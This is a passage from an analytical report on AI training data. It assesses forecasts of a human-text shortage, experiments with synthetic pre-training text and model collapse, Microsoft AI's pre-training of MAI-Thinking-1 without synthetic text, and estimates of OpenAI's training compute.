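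He also warns that "no change" can look like a brilliant forecast for a long time. If an event has a 2% chance of happening each year, a forecaster who says 0% beats one who correctly says 2% in every year without the event, with a Brier score of 0 against 0.0004 (lower is better). If the event happens once in fifty years, the 0% forecaster ends with a total score of 1.00 and the 2% forecaster with 0.98, so the better forecaster gains an advantage only in the year of the event. Someone who always predicts that labs will keep their current methods could build up a good record in the same way until a lab switches.

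For vague concepts, Sempere suggests asking several overlapping questions instead of looking for one perfect definition. With synthetic data, one could ask separately about the share of pre-training tokens that are synthetic, the use of rewritten web pages, and the number of labs that report either. He also wanted much more systematic data collection, including the number of organisations whose largest models are within one or two orders of magnitude of the record. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* (2025) describes a public database of this sort, updated daily, that is well suited to resolving questions about compute. To resolve a question about synthetic text or distillation, somebody would still have to read each lab's reports and record what they contain.

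## Synthetic text in pre-training

Papers on synthetic pre-training tend to start from the forecast that labs will run out of human text. In *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues (2022) estimated that training sets for language models were growing by more than 50% a year and the stock of text on the internet by about 7%, so the training sets would eventually catch up. They put the stock of high-quality text (books, news, scientific papers, Wikipedia and filtered web pages) at about 9 trillion words and expected labs to exhaust it before 2026.

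Two years later, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) revised *Will we run out of data?*, estimating the usable stock at around 300 trillion tokens and projecting that it would be fully used between 2026 and 2032. Epoch AI's summary of the revision, which has the same title, gives a 90% interval of 100 to 1,000 trillion tokens for the stock. The range of dates is an 80% interval, with a median of 2028.

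The estimate grew because of two findings. First, models trained on carefully filtered web pages can outperform models trained on curated collections. Web pages are far more abundant, so this finding multiplied the old figure of about 10 trillion tokens by five. Second, developers can train on the same text several times with little loss, which multiplied the figure again by two to five. The result is 100 to 250 trillion tokens, somewhat below the published central estimate but within its interval.

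### From a stock of text to a date

The date depends on how much text a lab needs for a given amount of compute. Villalobos and colleagues averaged two projections of training-set size. One continues past growth. The other combines the $6ND$ rule with the ratio of 20 tokens per parameter that Hoffmann and colleagues found for dense models. If $D = 20N$, then $C = 6 \times (D/20) \times D$, and so

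$$D = \sqrt{\frac{20}{6}\,C}$$

A training run of $5 \times 10^{28}$ FLOP would need about 400 trillion tokens, which is roughly the amount at which projected demand equals the projected stock in 2028.

A lab that overtrains its models needs more text for the same compute. Training on $D$ tokens at $r$ tokens per parameter takes $C = 6D^2/r$ FLOP. The table applies this formula to 300 trillion tokens. It assumes that the largest training run grows fivefold a year from July 2025, starting from Grok 4, which used $5 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP and is the largest run known to Epoch AI.

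| Tokens per active parameter | FLOP at which a run uses 300 trillion tokens | Date on the fivefold trend |
|---|---|---|
| 20 (optimum for dense models) | $2.7 \times 10^{28}$ | early 2028 |
| 100 (five times overtrained) | $5.4 \times 10^{27}$ | start of 2027 |
| 150 (Microsoft AI's optimum for its sparse design) | $3.6 \times 10^{27}$ | autumn 2026 |
| 860 (Microsoft AI's actual model) | $6.3 \times 10^{26}$ | autumn 2025 |

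The first two rows agree with the published dates, since Epoch AI expected labs to use all the available text by 2027 if they overtrained fivefold. But its forecast used the ratio for dense models. If Microsoft AI is right about sparse ones, a lab that builds a mixture of experts could run short of text more than a year before the median date, even without overtraining. The table also assumes that all the compute goes into pre-training, so a lab that puts much of it into RL would need less text and run short later.

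The training sets that developers have disclosed are much smaller than the estimated stock of text. Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens in 2024, and Microsoft AI pre-trained a model on 30 trillion, a tenth of that stock. At the usual 0.8 words per token, even Llama 3's training set came to about 12 trillion words, more than the 9 trillion that the first forecast expected to be available. Labs could exceed that figure because there was more usable web text than the researchers had thought.

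The forecast covers only public text. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that closed platforms such as Facebook hold about a quadrillion ($10^{15}$) tokens, and messaging apps another quadrillion. They think training on this text would delay the shortage by only about a year and a half and would gravely violate users' privacy. Paying people to write more looks impractical, since ten million people typing 40 words a minute for eight hours a day would produce 70 trillion words a year and cost hundreds of billions of dollars. A lab could also enlarge the model and keep the text fixed. Epoch AI estimates that this is worth up to a hundredfold increase in compute before the gains level off.

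The researchers expected progress to continue, with labs investing successfully in synthetic data, in other kinds of data such as images, and in learning more from less text. This was a fairly bold forecast in 2024, because by Epoch AI's own account, synthetic data had reliably helped only in narrow fields such as mathematics and programming.

### Three ways to produce the text

One method is to have a model write textbook-style material from little more than a topic. In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) took keywords from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and prompted a 7-billion-parameter model to write textbooks for different audiences. The chapters averaged about 450 tokens and often ended with exercises. Every fact in such a chapter comes from the model that wrote it.

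Rephrasing produces synthetic text from an existing page. In *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) gave a generator a web page and prompted it to rewrite the page as a table, an FAQ, a tutorial or a mathematical word problem.

Take a page from a food forum about coffeehouses in San Diego. It opens with leftover navigation links, and then somebody asks for recommendations and rates a few places. Caffe Calabria has the best coffee in the city but closes very early. Café Lestat buys its beans from Calabria, but the baristas don't know how to make a good espresso. The table prompt asks for the key information in a table, followed by one question and its answer. A generator might turn the page into this:

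| Coffeehouse | Coffee | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Caffe Calabria | Best cappuccino in the city | Closes very early |
| Café Lestat | Uses Calabria's beans | Poorly made espresso |

The question could be which coffeehouse uses another's beans, and the answer would be Café Lestat. The rewritten text omits the links and states directly a relation that a reader of the original had to pick out of a complaint. With the mathematics prompt, the generator would have to invent prices or quantities, because the page contains none. The developer repeats the process over millions of pages and mixes the output with ordinary web text. Most of Niklaus and colleagues' experiments used equal parts of each.

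Rephrasing existing text is cheap. Niklaus and colleagues produced FinePhrase, a dataset of 486 billion rephrased tokens, in about 14,700 hours of H100 time, which would cost around $29,000 at $2 an hour. Ten million typists would need a year to type 70 trillion words, while generating that many at FinePhrase's speed would cost about $5 million. But the typists could write down things that aren't on the web yet, and a rephrased page adds little or no new information about the world.

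A third method does without a finished outside model. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Bootstrapped Pretraining*, first pre-trained a model on a fixed collection of documents. They then converted each document into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its content, and used the vectors to find pairs of similar documents, such as a scientific paper and the code that implements it. Next, they trained the model further to write the second document of a pair, $d_2$, when given the first, $d_1$, by maximising

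$$\sum_{(d_1,\,d_2)} \log p(d_2 \mid d_1)$$

Finally, they gave this "synthesizer" documents from the original collection, had it write a related document for each, and trained a model from scratch on both the human and synthetic text.

Ordinary pre-training treats each document separately, so it doesn't directly teach the model how documents relate. Yang and colleagues explain the possible gain by supposing that related documents share a hidden concept $c$:

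$$p(d_2 \mid d_1) = \int p(d_2 \mid c)\, p(c \mid d_1)\, dc$$

To predict $d_2$ well, the synthesizer has to infer the concept from $d_1$ and then write something else about it. From the coffeehouse page, one of the paper's examples, it wrote an essay about espresso machines and beans. It also wrote a promotional article praising Café Lestat's baristas, whom the original page complained about. Such errors were common. An automated fact-checker found mistakes in 15.1% of synthetic documents from a small experiment and 8.7% from a larger one, compared with 1.8% of real documents.

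### Tests against human text

The main experiments used models far below the frontier. Their scores come from different tests, so they can't be compared between rows.

| Experiment | Parameters | Training tokens | Synthetic share | Baseline | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeyondWeb | 8 billion | 180 billion | 40% | RedPajama, lightly filtered web text | 63.7 against 56.6 |
| Niklaus and colleagues, mathematics prompt | 1.2 billion | 21 billion | 50% | DCLM, well-filtered web text | 15.3 against 13.8 |
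| Yang and colleagues | 3 billion | 1 trillion | 12.5% | 50 billion human tokens repeated 20 times | 57.3 against 56.6 |
| Kang and colleagues, rephrased text | up to 3 billion | up to 200 billion | 33% | unfiltered Common Crawl | same loss 5 to 10 times faster at larger data budgets |

BeyondWeb is a rephrasing method from DatologyAI, a company that sells data curation and so has an interest in the result. *Lessons from Scaling Synthetic Data for Trillion-scale Pretraining* (DatologyAI, 2025) reports that a model trained on BeyondWeb data matched the RedPajama baseline after 23.2 billion tokens instead of 180 billion, which is 7.7 times faster, not counting the compute spent on rephrasing. The rephrased pages came from a high-quality part of DCLM, so some of the lead over RedPajama probably comes from choosing better pages. BeyondWeb's 2.6-point lead over Nemotron-Synth, a set of good web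 pages that NVIDIA had rephrased, is a fairer measure.

The measured benefit of synthetic text depends heavily on the baseline. When Niklaus and colleagues, most of whom work at the open-model company Hugging Face, compared existing datasets, NVIDIA's rephrased pages scored 13.5, no better than the 13.8 for DCLM, a set of well-filtered human text. Text generated with their own four prompts beat DCLM by 0.5 to 1.5 points. Repeating a run with different random seeds moved scores by about 0.2 to 0.5 points, so the gain from the mathematics prompt looks real, but the gain from the tutorial prompt could be mostly chance. Choosing a better generator raised the best score to 17.2.

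Much of the improvement came from questions about a given passage, where the table format added 18.7 points. The same format lowered scores by 1.6 points on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the sensible continuation of a text. Niklaus and colleagues warn that data can match a benchmark's format without being better in general. During post-training, labs teach models to answer questions anyway, so some of the benefit may disappear before a model is released.

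Kang and colleagues avoided this problem by measuring how badly each model predicted the next token (its loss) on human text kept out of training. They trained more than 1,000 models. Training on rephrased text alone was no better than training on web text, but a mixture of one-third rephrased text and two-thirds web text did much better. Textbooks alone were clearly worse than web text. A mixture with one-third textbooks overtook pure web text after about 20 billion tokens, but a mixture with two-thirds never did. The study's main weakness is that its baseline was unfiltered Common Crawl, which no serious lab would train on without cleaning.

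The two studies disagree about how much synthetic text to use. Kang and colleagues found that about 30% rephrased text worked best, while Niklaus and colleagues got their highest scores at 60% to 80%. Much of this gap probably comes from measuring loss on human text in one study and scores on question benchmarks in the other, since each measure favors training text that resembles its test material. Frontier labs care about both measures. Kang and colleagues' fitted curves also suggest that larger models tolerate less synthetic text, although Niklaus and colleagues still saw gains with models of up to 6.2 billion parameters.

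The experiments all show that the generator can be small. DatologyAI saw only marginal gains beyond 3 billion parameters, and Niklaus and colleagues saw almost none beyond 1 billion. In Kang and colleagues' tests, a generator with 8 billion parameters beat one with 3 billion, but one with 70 billion was no better than the one with 8 billion. If the new model were mainly learning the generator's knowledge, a larger generator should help more than this. Most of the benefit seems to come from rearranging the text, which makes rephrasing rather different from distillation.

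Variety in the generated text matters too. With the mathematics prompt, Alibaba's Qwen 3 followed the instructions in all 1,000 outputs that Niklaus and colleagues checked, while SmolLM2, a small Hugging Face model, produced a complete solution only 68% of the time. SmolLM2's outputs were still better training data. In a larger sample of 10,000 Qwen outputs, 7,619 began with the same word.

Two of the groups tested what happens when human text is scarce. DatologyAI found that having a model continue existing web pages was only slightly better than repeating them, while text written to fill gaps in the web data helped much more. Yang and colleagues also compared synthetic text with fresh human text. In their smaller experiment, the model had 10 billion tokens of human text and enough compute to train on 200 billion. Repeating the human text 20 times gave an average score of 49.5% on question-answering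 benchmarks. Replacing part of the repetition with 75 billion synthetic tokens raised the score to 51.7%, and training on 200 billion tokens of fresh human text raised it to 54.6%. The synthetic text therefore gave a little over 40% of the improvement that fresh human text did. In the larger experiment, the share was about half.

That second figure is less impressive than it sounds, because the whole gap was only 1.5 points. The model trained on the synthetic mixture also beat the one trained on far more human text on three of the seven benchmarks, which suggests noise. On the more direct measure of predicting unseen text, synthetic data closed only about a sixth of the gap. Repeating everything 20 times also makes for a weak baseline. Yang and colleagues cite earlier work in which up to four repetitions did almost no harm, and a lab with trillions of tokens can usually stay near that number.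 *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) extends the method to a model with 6 billion parameters.

Rephrasing could also postpone the shortage by making poor pages usable. Niklaus and colleagues trained one model on low-quality web text alone, which scored 8.8, and another on high-quality text alone, which scored 11.8. A third model, trained on half high-quality text and half rephrased low-quality text, scored 13.0. The estimate of 300 trillion tokens excludes text that is too low in quality to train on, so if this result holds at scale, the usable stock is larger than the forecast assumed.

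### Model collapse

The best-known objection to training on synthetic text comes from Shumailov and colleagues (2024), who studied what happens when each model trains on the previous model's output. *Context Collapse* (2026), which surveys this research, describes the result as a progressive loss of the original distribution. Rare events disappear first, and the model's behaviour narrows.

A simple calculation shows why. Imagine that one page in a million mentions some rare fact, and that each model writes a million pages for its successor. Even if the model reproduces the frequency perfectly, the chance that none of its pages mentions the fact is

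$$(1 - 10^{-6})^{10^{6}} \approx 0.37$$

If the successor trains only on those pages, it can't learn the fact or pass it on. Later generations can lose more facts but can't recover any.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) replied that developers can keep the human text. If they add each model's output to the original data instead of replacing it, the page with the rare fact stays in the training set. Its share of the data may shrink as synthetic text accumulates, but later models can still learn the fact from the original page rather than from another model's output.

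Dohmatob and colleagues then made the stronger claim that even a small amount of synthetic text can stop a model from improving as its training set grows. The proposed reason is that synthetic text differs slightly from real text, and collecting more of the same mixture doesn't remove the difference. Kang and colleagues give the amount as 1%, in an experiment with a 124-million-parameter model and simple stories, and *Context Collapse* gives 0.1%. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) accepts that small shares can cause collapse and that collapse is inevitable when a model trains on synthetic text alone, but cites a proof that a high enough share of real data keeps training stable.

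These results are compatible with the gains from rephrasing because the theory assumes that human data is a perfect sample of what the model should learn, so any departure from it does harm. Raw web pages fall short of this because they contain advertising, broken formatting and leftover links, and rephrasing can remove more error than it introduces. Kang and colleagues found no sign of collapse with rephrased text, but they did find the predicted pattern of higher loss with textbook-style text.

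The source page therefore seems to be an important condition. A rephrased page takes its subject and most of its facts from something a person wrote, while a textbook generated from a keyword takes them from a model. Keeping ordinary web text in the mixture also helps. In Niklaus and colleagues' tests, training on synthetic text alone gave worse results than training on the mixture for every prompt, though by only 0.1 points for the mathematics prompt. Where a program can check the answers, as in mathematics and code, developers can also discard errors before training the next model.

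*It's All Training* (2026) challenges the need for human text in the mixture. It describes a 600-million-parameter model trained only on SYNTH, a synthetic dataset of questions, answers and reasoning. This model beat two otherwise identical models, one trained on Wikipedia and the other on educational PDF documents, by 16 to 17 points on multiple-choice questions and 11 to 14 on open-ended ones. But the comparison favoured the SYNTH model, because its training data, like the tests, contained questions and answers, while the other two models had only brief fine-tuning to learn the format. In Niklaus and colleagues' comparison of existing datasets, SYNTH scored 10.0, far below DCLM's 13.8.

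None of these experiments repeats the cycle over several generations at a realistic scale, the scenario that worried Shumailov and colleagues. Labs may be repeating it unintentionally, because the models that now generate synthetic text were probably trained on some themselves, and each new web crawl collects more of it.

### Which labs use it

The clearest recent disclosure comes from Arcee, a company with far fewer resources than the frontier labs. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes a model trained on 17 trillion tokens, sampled from a mixture of 20 trillion. DatologyAI prepared the data and generated more than 8 trillion synthetic tokens, about 6.5 trillion of them by rephrasing web pages. If all the synthetic tokens entered the mixture once, they made up about 40% of it. Microsoft reported a similar share for Phi-4 in 2024, with more emphasis on textbook-style material.

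| Developer and model | Date | Stage | Disclosed amount of synthetic text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, Phi-4 | 2024 | pre-training | about 40% |
| NVIDIA, Nemotron | 2025 | pre-training | hundreds of billions of tokens, according to Niklaus and colleagues |
| Alibaba, Qwen 3 | 2025 | pre-training | hundreds of billions of tokens, according to Niklaus and colleagues |
| Moonshot, Kimi K2 | 2025 | pre-training | rephrasing, according to DatologyAI; no share given |
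| Meta, Llama 4 | 2025 | mid-training | synthetic reasoning data, according to Kang and colleagues; no share given |
| Arcee, Trinity Large | 2026 | pre-training | over 8 trillion tokens generated; about 40% of the mixture if all used once |
| xAI, Grok | 2025 | unclear | rephrasing, according to DatologyAI; share undisclosed |
| OpenAI, GPT-5 | 2025 | unclear | synthetic data, according to DatologyAI; share undisclosed |
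| Anthropic and Google, flagship models | 2025–2026 | undisclosed | share undisclosed |

The evidence is weaker for models closer to the frontier. DatologyAI lists Kimi K2, Qwen 2.5, Grok and GPT-5 as models whose developers report "substantial use of and/or meaningful gains from" rephrasing. That wording could describe a lab that rephrased trillions of tokens or one that only saw good results in an experiment, and DatologyAI wants to sell the technique. Arcee, the best-documented user, is a DatologyAI customer. "Hundreds of billions of tokens" can also be a small share of the training data, since 300 billion would be only 1% of a training set the size of Microsoft AI's.

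### Verdicts on the two forecasts

The forecast of a shortage is *undecided*. Its window, 2026 to 2032, has only just opened, and the known training sets use at most about a tenth of the estimated stock. A closed lab that trained a sparse model on an unusually large amount of text could be much closer to the limit, but nobody outside would know. The original forecast, that high-quality text would be gone before 2026, is best regarded as withdrawn. The forecasters replaced their estimate of the stock before that date, and Microsoft AI still found enough text in 2026 to pre-train without any model-written material.

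Villalobos and colleagues expected developers to adopt alternative sources of data before human text ran out. This is *confirmed*, since the developers of Phi-4 and Trinity Large, both released models, have said that a large share of the training data was synthetic. Their stronger claim, that synthetic text will keep models improving once human text is exhausted, remains *undecided* because no lab is known to have reached that point. Developers seem to use synthetic text mainly because a model can learn more per token from a rephrased page, which would be a reason to rephrase even if human text were unlimited.

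Adoption by the leading labs is also *undecided*. None of the five labs in the sample question about synthetic text (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI) has yet disclosed a share that would count towards the 10% threshold.

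## Microsoft's MAI-Thinking-1, pre-trained without synthetic text

The leading labs say little about how much synthetic text they use, but Microsoft AI says it used none to pre-train its first reasoning model. MAI-Thinking-1, announced in June 2026, is the model with 35 billion active parameters from the first section. Microsoft AI describes its 30 trillion tokens of pre-training text as human-generated. The company generated no text for this stage, tried to remove AI-generated pages from the text it collected, and used no public training datasets. It also ruled out distillation from other companies' models at every stage.

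### The reasons, and a missing comparison

Microsoft AI's first design principle is that capabilities should be "learned, not inherited". The company accepts that distillation, in which a model learns from another model's answers, is faster. But it argues that a model trained this way lacks the "steerability and robustness" it needs to keep improving through long runs of RL, which the company calls climbs. For the same reason, it wants the model to learn from human knowledge during pre-training rather than by imitating existing AI models.

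This argument fits textbooks written by a strong model better than rephrased web pages, which seem to owe little to the generator's own knowledge.

The report's pre-training chapter covers experiments on the model's architecture and on the mixture of human sources, but none compares a run with synthetic text to one without it, so the chapter doesn't test the principle. The newsletter writer Huang calls the claim about robustness plausible but unproven, and says the report "asserts the steerability payoff more than it measures it".

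Microsoft may also have had a commercial reason to exclude synthetic text, since it sells the model to businesses, which care where training data comes from. It had advertised "enterprise grade, clean and commercially licensed data". The Decoder's *Microsoft trained its MAI models on unlicensed web data* points out that the technical report contradicts this, since the sources include Common Crawl. The report therefore seems a better guide to the data policy than the advertising.

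### How Microsoft AI decides what to adopt

Microsoft AI tests other choices on a scaling ladder, a series of models ranging from 365 million to about 36 billion active parameters. Within one experiment, every model trains on the same number of tokens per active parameter. If a change helps, it becomes part of the baseline for the next experiment.

To measure a change, the company first fits a curve to the baseline models, where $L$ is the loss, $C$ the training cost, and $A$, $\alpha$ and $E$ are constants:

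$$L = f(C) = A\,C^{-\alpha} + E$$

$E$ is the loss that would remain however much the lab spent. A candidate model then reaches loss $L'$ at cost $C'$. The efficiency gain (EG) is the cost at which the baseline would reach the same loss, divided by what the candidate cost:

$$\text{EG} = \frac{f^{-1}(L')}{C'} = \frac{1}{C'}\left(\frac{A}{L' - E}\right)^{1/\alpha}$$

A gain of 1.3 means that the baseline would need 30% more training cost to match the candidate.

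One of the experiments concerned where to put the experts. The baseline alternates layers of experts with small dense layers, while the candidate had experts in every layer, including one that processes every token. Microsoft AI calculated separate gains for code, science and engineering, mathematics, general knowledge and multilingual text. Code gets half the weight in the average. With cost measured in FLOP, the result is

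$$0.5(1.03) + 0.175(1.04) + 0.175(1.06) + 0.1(0.99) + 0.05(1.05) \approx 1.03$$

By this measure the candidate was 3% better. But the chips ran it less efficiently, and measured by training time, the gain was only 0.82. The candidate therefore took $1/0.82 \approx 1.22$ times as long as the baseline to reach the same loss, and Microsoft AI kept the baseline.

The ladder is necessary because a gain in small models can vanish in large ones. Suppose the baseline has $\alpha = 0.100$, and a new data source lowers the loss of small models but changes the exponent to 0.095 (both numbers are invented). If $E$ stays the same, the efficiency gain is multiplied by $10^{-0.05} \approx 0.89$ with every tenfold increase in compute. From the bottom of the ladder to the top, active parameters and tokens each grow about 98-fold, so compute grows about 9,500-fold. A gain of 1.30 at the bottom would become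 0.82 at the top, so a lab that tested only its smallest models would adopt a source that makes its final model worse.

Something similar happened with the science-heavy mixture described in the first section. Microsoft AI suspects that two repetitive sources, which a large model would soon exhaust, were responsible. They made up 11.8% of that mixture and 0.3% of the code-heavy one. Synthetic text could have the same weakness if the generator keeps producing similar documents. Most published experiments on synthetic text used small models, so they don't settle whether Microsoft AI lost anything by excluding it.

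Running the comparison on the ladder wouldn't fully settle the question either. Microsoft AI judges its base models by how well they predict text kept out of training, and much of that text is human work, such as its own code and solutions it paid experts to write. Like the measure in Kang and colleagues' experiments, this one probably favours human training data.

### Keeping model-written text out

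The company's web crawl covered about 1.2 trillion pages. Filters, including blocks on adult and piracy-related sites, reduced these to 794 billion, according to the report as quoted by Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about language models. Near the end of the process, the company ran its filter for AI-written content, removed benchmark questions and searched for duplicates a final time. Microsoft AI also excluded everything from Hugging Face, a site that hosts many public datasets. Where it used a language model to extract text from a page, the model could delete passages but not add any.

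Microsoft AI says only that it made "an effort to avoid and remove" AI-written text. It collected web pages until September 2025 and code until June 2025, long after chatbots and coding assistants had come into wide use. Even a good filter would miss some of their output. If a tenth of the web text came from models and the filter caught 90% of that without discarding any human text, about 1.1% of what remained would be model-written, or about 50 billion of the 4.5 trillion tokens of general web text in the training run. These shares are hypothetical, and outsiders can't measure the real ones because Microsoft AI hasn't disclosed its full list of datasets.

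Code is probably harder to filter than prose, since a short function can look the same whether a person or a model wrote it. Code is also the largest part of the mixture, at 54.6% of the training tokens.

Tools from other companies still influenced the data. Microsoft AI used a small Qwen model from Alibaba to group documents with similar meanings, so that it could keep only a few from each group. It also used an OpenAI tokenizer, which splits text into tokens. Neither tool generated training text. Microsoft AI's *MAI Thinking 1 Data Summary* adds that the company used synthetic data to help with quality classification, captioning and metadata while preparing the pre-training data. This is compatible with the policy as long as the captions were used only to sort documents.

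Microsoft AI could exclude synthetic text from pre-training partly because it had so much other text. After removing duplicates, it had 29.2 trillion tokens, and the final mixture drew on at most about 17 trillion of them. But it was short of the kinds of text it wanted most. It went through its mathematics text more than five times, while using barely half of its general web text and 6% of its general multilingual text.

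Mid-training also used no synthetic text, and all 3.55 trillion tokens came from the pre-training collection. Microsoft AI raised science and mathematics to 35% of the mixture, kept code at 55% and left 10% for everything else. To prepare the model for RL, it searched its PDFs for documents in which people reason through a problem, and filtered out those that merely state facts. Other developers have used model-written reasoning text for this purpose.

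### Where model-written material enters

Microsoft excludes synthetic text only until the end of mid-training. Bouchard notes in *What Did Microsoft's MAI Model Actually Train On?* that the company's claim is narrower than it may sound, because the model later trains on a great deal of its own output.

Reinforcement learning (RL) requires problems that the model sometimes solves and sometimes fails. Microsoft AI has the model attempt each suitable problem 128 times and trains on those attempts only if between 10% and 80% are correct, because the model can learn little about what to change from a group in which nearly all attempts succeed or nearly all fail.

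Microsoft AI also used self-distillation, in which a lab fine-tunes a model on reasoning that an earlier version of the same model wrote. The company collected successful attempts from its RL runs, fine-tuned the mid-trained model on about a million of them, and then resumed RL. It did this when accumulated numerical errors had made a run collapse, and when a better base model became available and it wanted to keep the progress already made.

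These experiments are the closest thing to evidence for the "learned, not inherited" principle. About a million examples were enough for the new model to match the old one. Microsoft AI warns that using far more can narrow the range of the model's answers, leaving it little to explore when RL resumes. Examples from several strong versions of the model also worked better than examples from the final version alone. So too much imitation, or imitation of too uniform a source, can hold back later learning. But moderate imitation did so little harm that the company used it repeatedly. The experiments don't show that a million examples from another company's model would have worked any worse.

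Microsoft AI also used distillation to produce the finished model. It trained three specialists with RL, one for science and mathematics, one for coding and software tool use, and one for helpfulness and safety. It then fine-tuned a single model on the specialists' outputs and gave that model a short final round of RL. This doesn't break the rule against third-party distillation, because all three specialists were built from the company's own base model.

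Models also helped write the tasks. For the science and mathematics set of more than 5 million problems, models turned multiple-choice questions and proofs into questions with checkable answers. For coding, Microsoft started from 102 million proposed changes to public software projects and ended with 265,617 verified tasks. Models wrote new problems and tests where a project ran correctly but its task was too vague or poorly tested. According to Kili Technology's *Data Story*, models also generated the practice environments for tool use.

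Microsoft AI doesn't name the models that rewrote and solved the science problems. If some came from other companies, MAI-Thinking-1 was trained on questions that those companies' models had worded or selected, though it wasn't trained to copy their answers.

### Results

Microsoft AI reports that MAI-Thinking-1 scored 52.8% on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of solving problems in real software projects, and 97.0% on AIME 2025, an American mathematics competition for school students. The AIME 2025 score is too close to the maximum to separate strong models. AIME 2026, on which the model scored 94.5%, is a slightly better test because it took place after the company had collected the web pages and code for training.

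All of these are the company's own measurements. Microsoft AI's *Introducing MAI Thinking 1* acknowledges that the other models' scores in its results table came from elsewhere, so differences in the test set-up could account for some of the gaps. The Free Press Journal's *Microsoft Unveils Seven In-House AI Models At Build 2026* (2026) reports Microsoft's claims that the model matches Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 on SWE-Bench Pro and that human raters preferred it to the smaller Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 1,350 blind comparisons. The Decoder's *Build 2026* (2026) rates the model lower based on the published scores, roughly level with DeepSeek V3.2, which was about six months old.

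Comparing base models gives better evidence about pre-training because it leaves out the effects of RL. Microsoft AI measured how many bits each model needs to encode a byte of unseen text, where fewer bits mean better prediction.

| Base model | Active / total parameters | Code | Science and engineering | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 37 billion / 685 billion | 0.2505 | 0.4149 | 0.4075 |
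| Kimi K2 | 32 billion / 1 trillion | 0.2478 | 0.4038 | 0.3853 |
| MAI-Thinking-1's base model | 35 billion / 1 trillion | 0.2441 | 0.3978 | 0.3844 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49 billion / 1.6 trillion | 0.2401 | 0.3939 | 0.3788 |

Kimi K2 is the closest model in size, and its developer used rephrased text. Microsoft's model needs about 1.5% fewer bits than Kimi K2 on code and science and 0.2% fewer on mathematics. But the models also differ in many other ways, and the code in this test came from Microsoft AI's own training software. The results show that a lab can build a competitive base model of this size without synthetic text, but they don't show that leaving it out helped.

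### What one refusal does to the forecast

A single lab that refuses to pre-train on synthetic text would disprove a forecast that all labs will do so, but would hardly change a forecast about most labs. In the earlier example of a technique that seven of eight labs use, if a ninth lab refused to use it, Laplace's estimate of the probability that the next lab uses it would fall from 0.80 to $(7+1)/(9+2) \approx 0.73$.

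Whether Microsoft's model counts as a refusal depends on how the forecast defines synthetic data:

| What the forecast counts | Does MAI-Thinking-1 qualify? |
|---|---|
| Model-written text makes up at least 10% of pre-training tokens | Almost certainly not |
| Any model-written text in pre-training, even by accident | Very probably, through pages and code that the filter missed |
| Models help to select the pre-training text | Yes |
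| Model-written text at any stage of training | Yes |
| Training on the outputs of another company's model | No, according to Microsoft AI |

The forecast also has to define what counts as a lab. Microsoft released Phi-4, which relied heavily on synthetic text, less than two years before MAI-Thinking-1, which was pre-trained without it. Microsoft would count as both adopting and rejecting synthetic text, so the forecast should name a model or a team. If the forecast covers only frontier labs, a model on a par with DeepSeek V3.2 may not have been good enough in June 2026 to qualify.

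For pre-training, the universal forecast is therefore *refuted* for developers in mid-2026, if it includes Microsoft AI and doesn't count accidental contamination. It remains *undecided* for frontier labs alone. Any version with a later deadline is also *undecided*, because Microsoft AI could still change its policy.

The policy may be harder to keep for Microsoft's next large model. According to Exame's *Microsoft usa 16 mil chips da Nvidia para treinar sua nova aposta* (2026), the company pre-trained MAI-Base-2, with 80 billion active parameters, on 16,000 chips for 38 days in August and September 2026. If the chips again ran at 20% of their nominal speed, the run used about $2.6 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP, enough to train on about 55 trillion tokens. That would be nearly twice all the text Microsoft AI had for the first model. It isn't clear whether the company collected more text, repeated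 more of what it had, or started to generate some.

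## OpenAI's training compute from GPT-4.5 to GPT-6 Astra

Microsoft AI used roughly four times as much compute to pre-train its second large model as its first. OpenAI used to increase training compute much more, by about 100 times with each whole-numbered generation of GPT. GPT-5 broke that pattern in August 2025. It probably took less compute to train than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released six months earlier. In September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and said it came from the company's largest training run.

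OpenAI hasn't published a FLOP figure for any of these models, so the last column of the table uses outside estimates.

| Model | Release | What OpenAI has said about training | Training compute in FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | no chip count or duration | $1.1 \times 10^{26}$ to $5.0 \times 10^{26}$ |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | no chip count or duration | about $6.6 \times 10^{25}$ (speculative) |
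| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | a new pre-trained base | no reliable estimate |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | largest run ever, on more than 100,000 chips | $2.3 \times 10^{26}$ if it took 30 days, $6.8 \times 10^{26}$ if 90 |

### Why GPT-5 was a step down

Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4.5 was trained on 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 90 to 165 days, probably from May to September 2024. It bases the number of chips partly on satellite images of a Microsoft data centre in Goodyear, Arizona. If the chips achieved 35% of their nominal speed, the two low values give $1.1 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP and the two high values give $5.0 \times 10^{26}$. The true figure is more likely to be somewhere in the middle, since either end requires both inputs to be extreme.

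Many people found GPT-4.5 disappointing. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Epoch analyst Josh You says he believes OpenAI thought GPT-4.5 was worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller model from Anthropic.

Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes the decrease to a change in post-training. Until about September 2024, most language models took around 100 times more compute to pre-train than to post-train. Researchers then found ways to use much more compute in post-training, by using RL to teach models to reason through problems. Suppose GPT-4.5 cost $200 million to pre-train and $2 million to post-train. With the new methods, $20 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training could give the same overall performance, reducing the total from $202 million to $22 million.

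These numbers are illustrative. At $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour, the inputs for GPT-4.5 above give a cost between $130 million and $1.2 billion. The tenfold saving in pre-training is also a rough estimate from limited data, and it varies between benchmarks.

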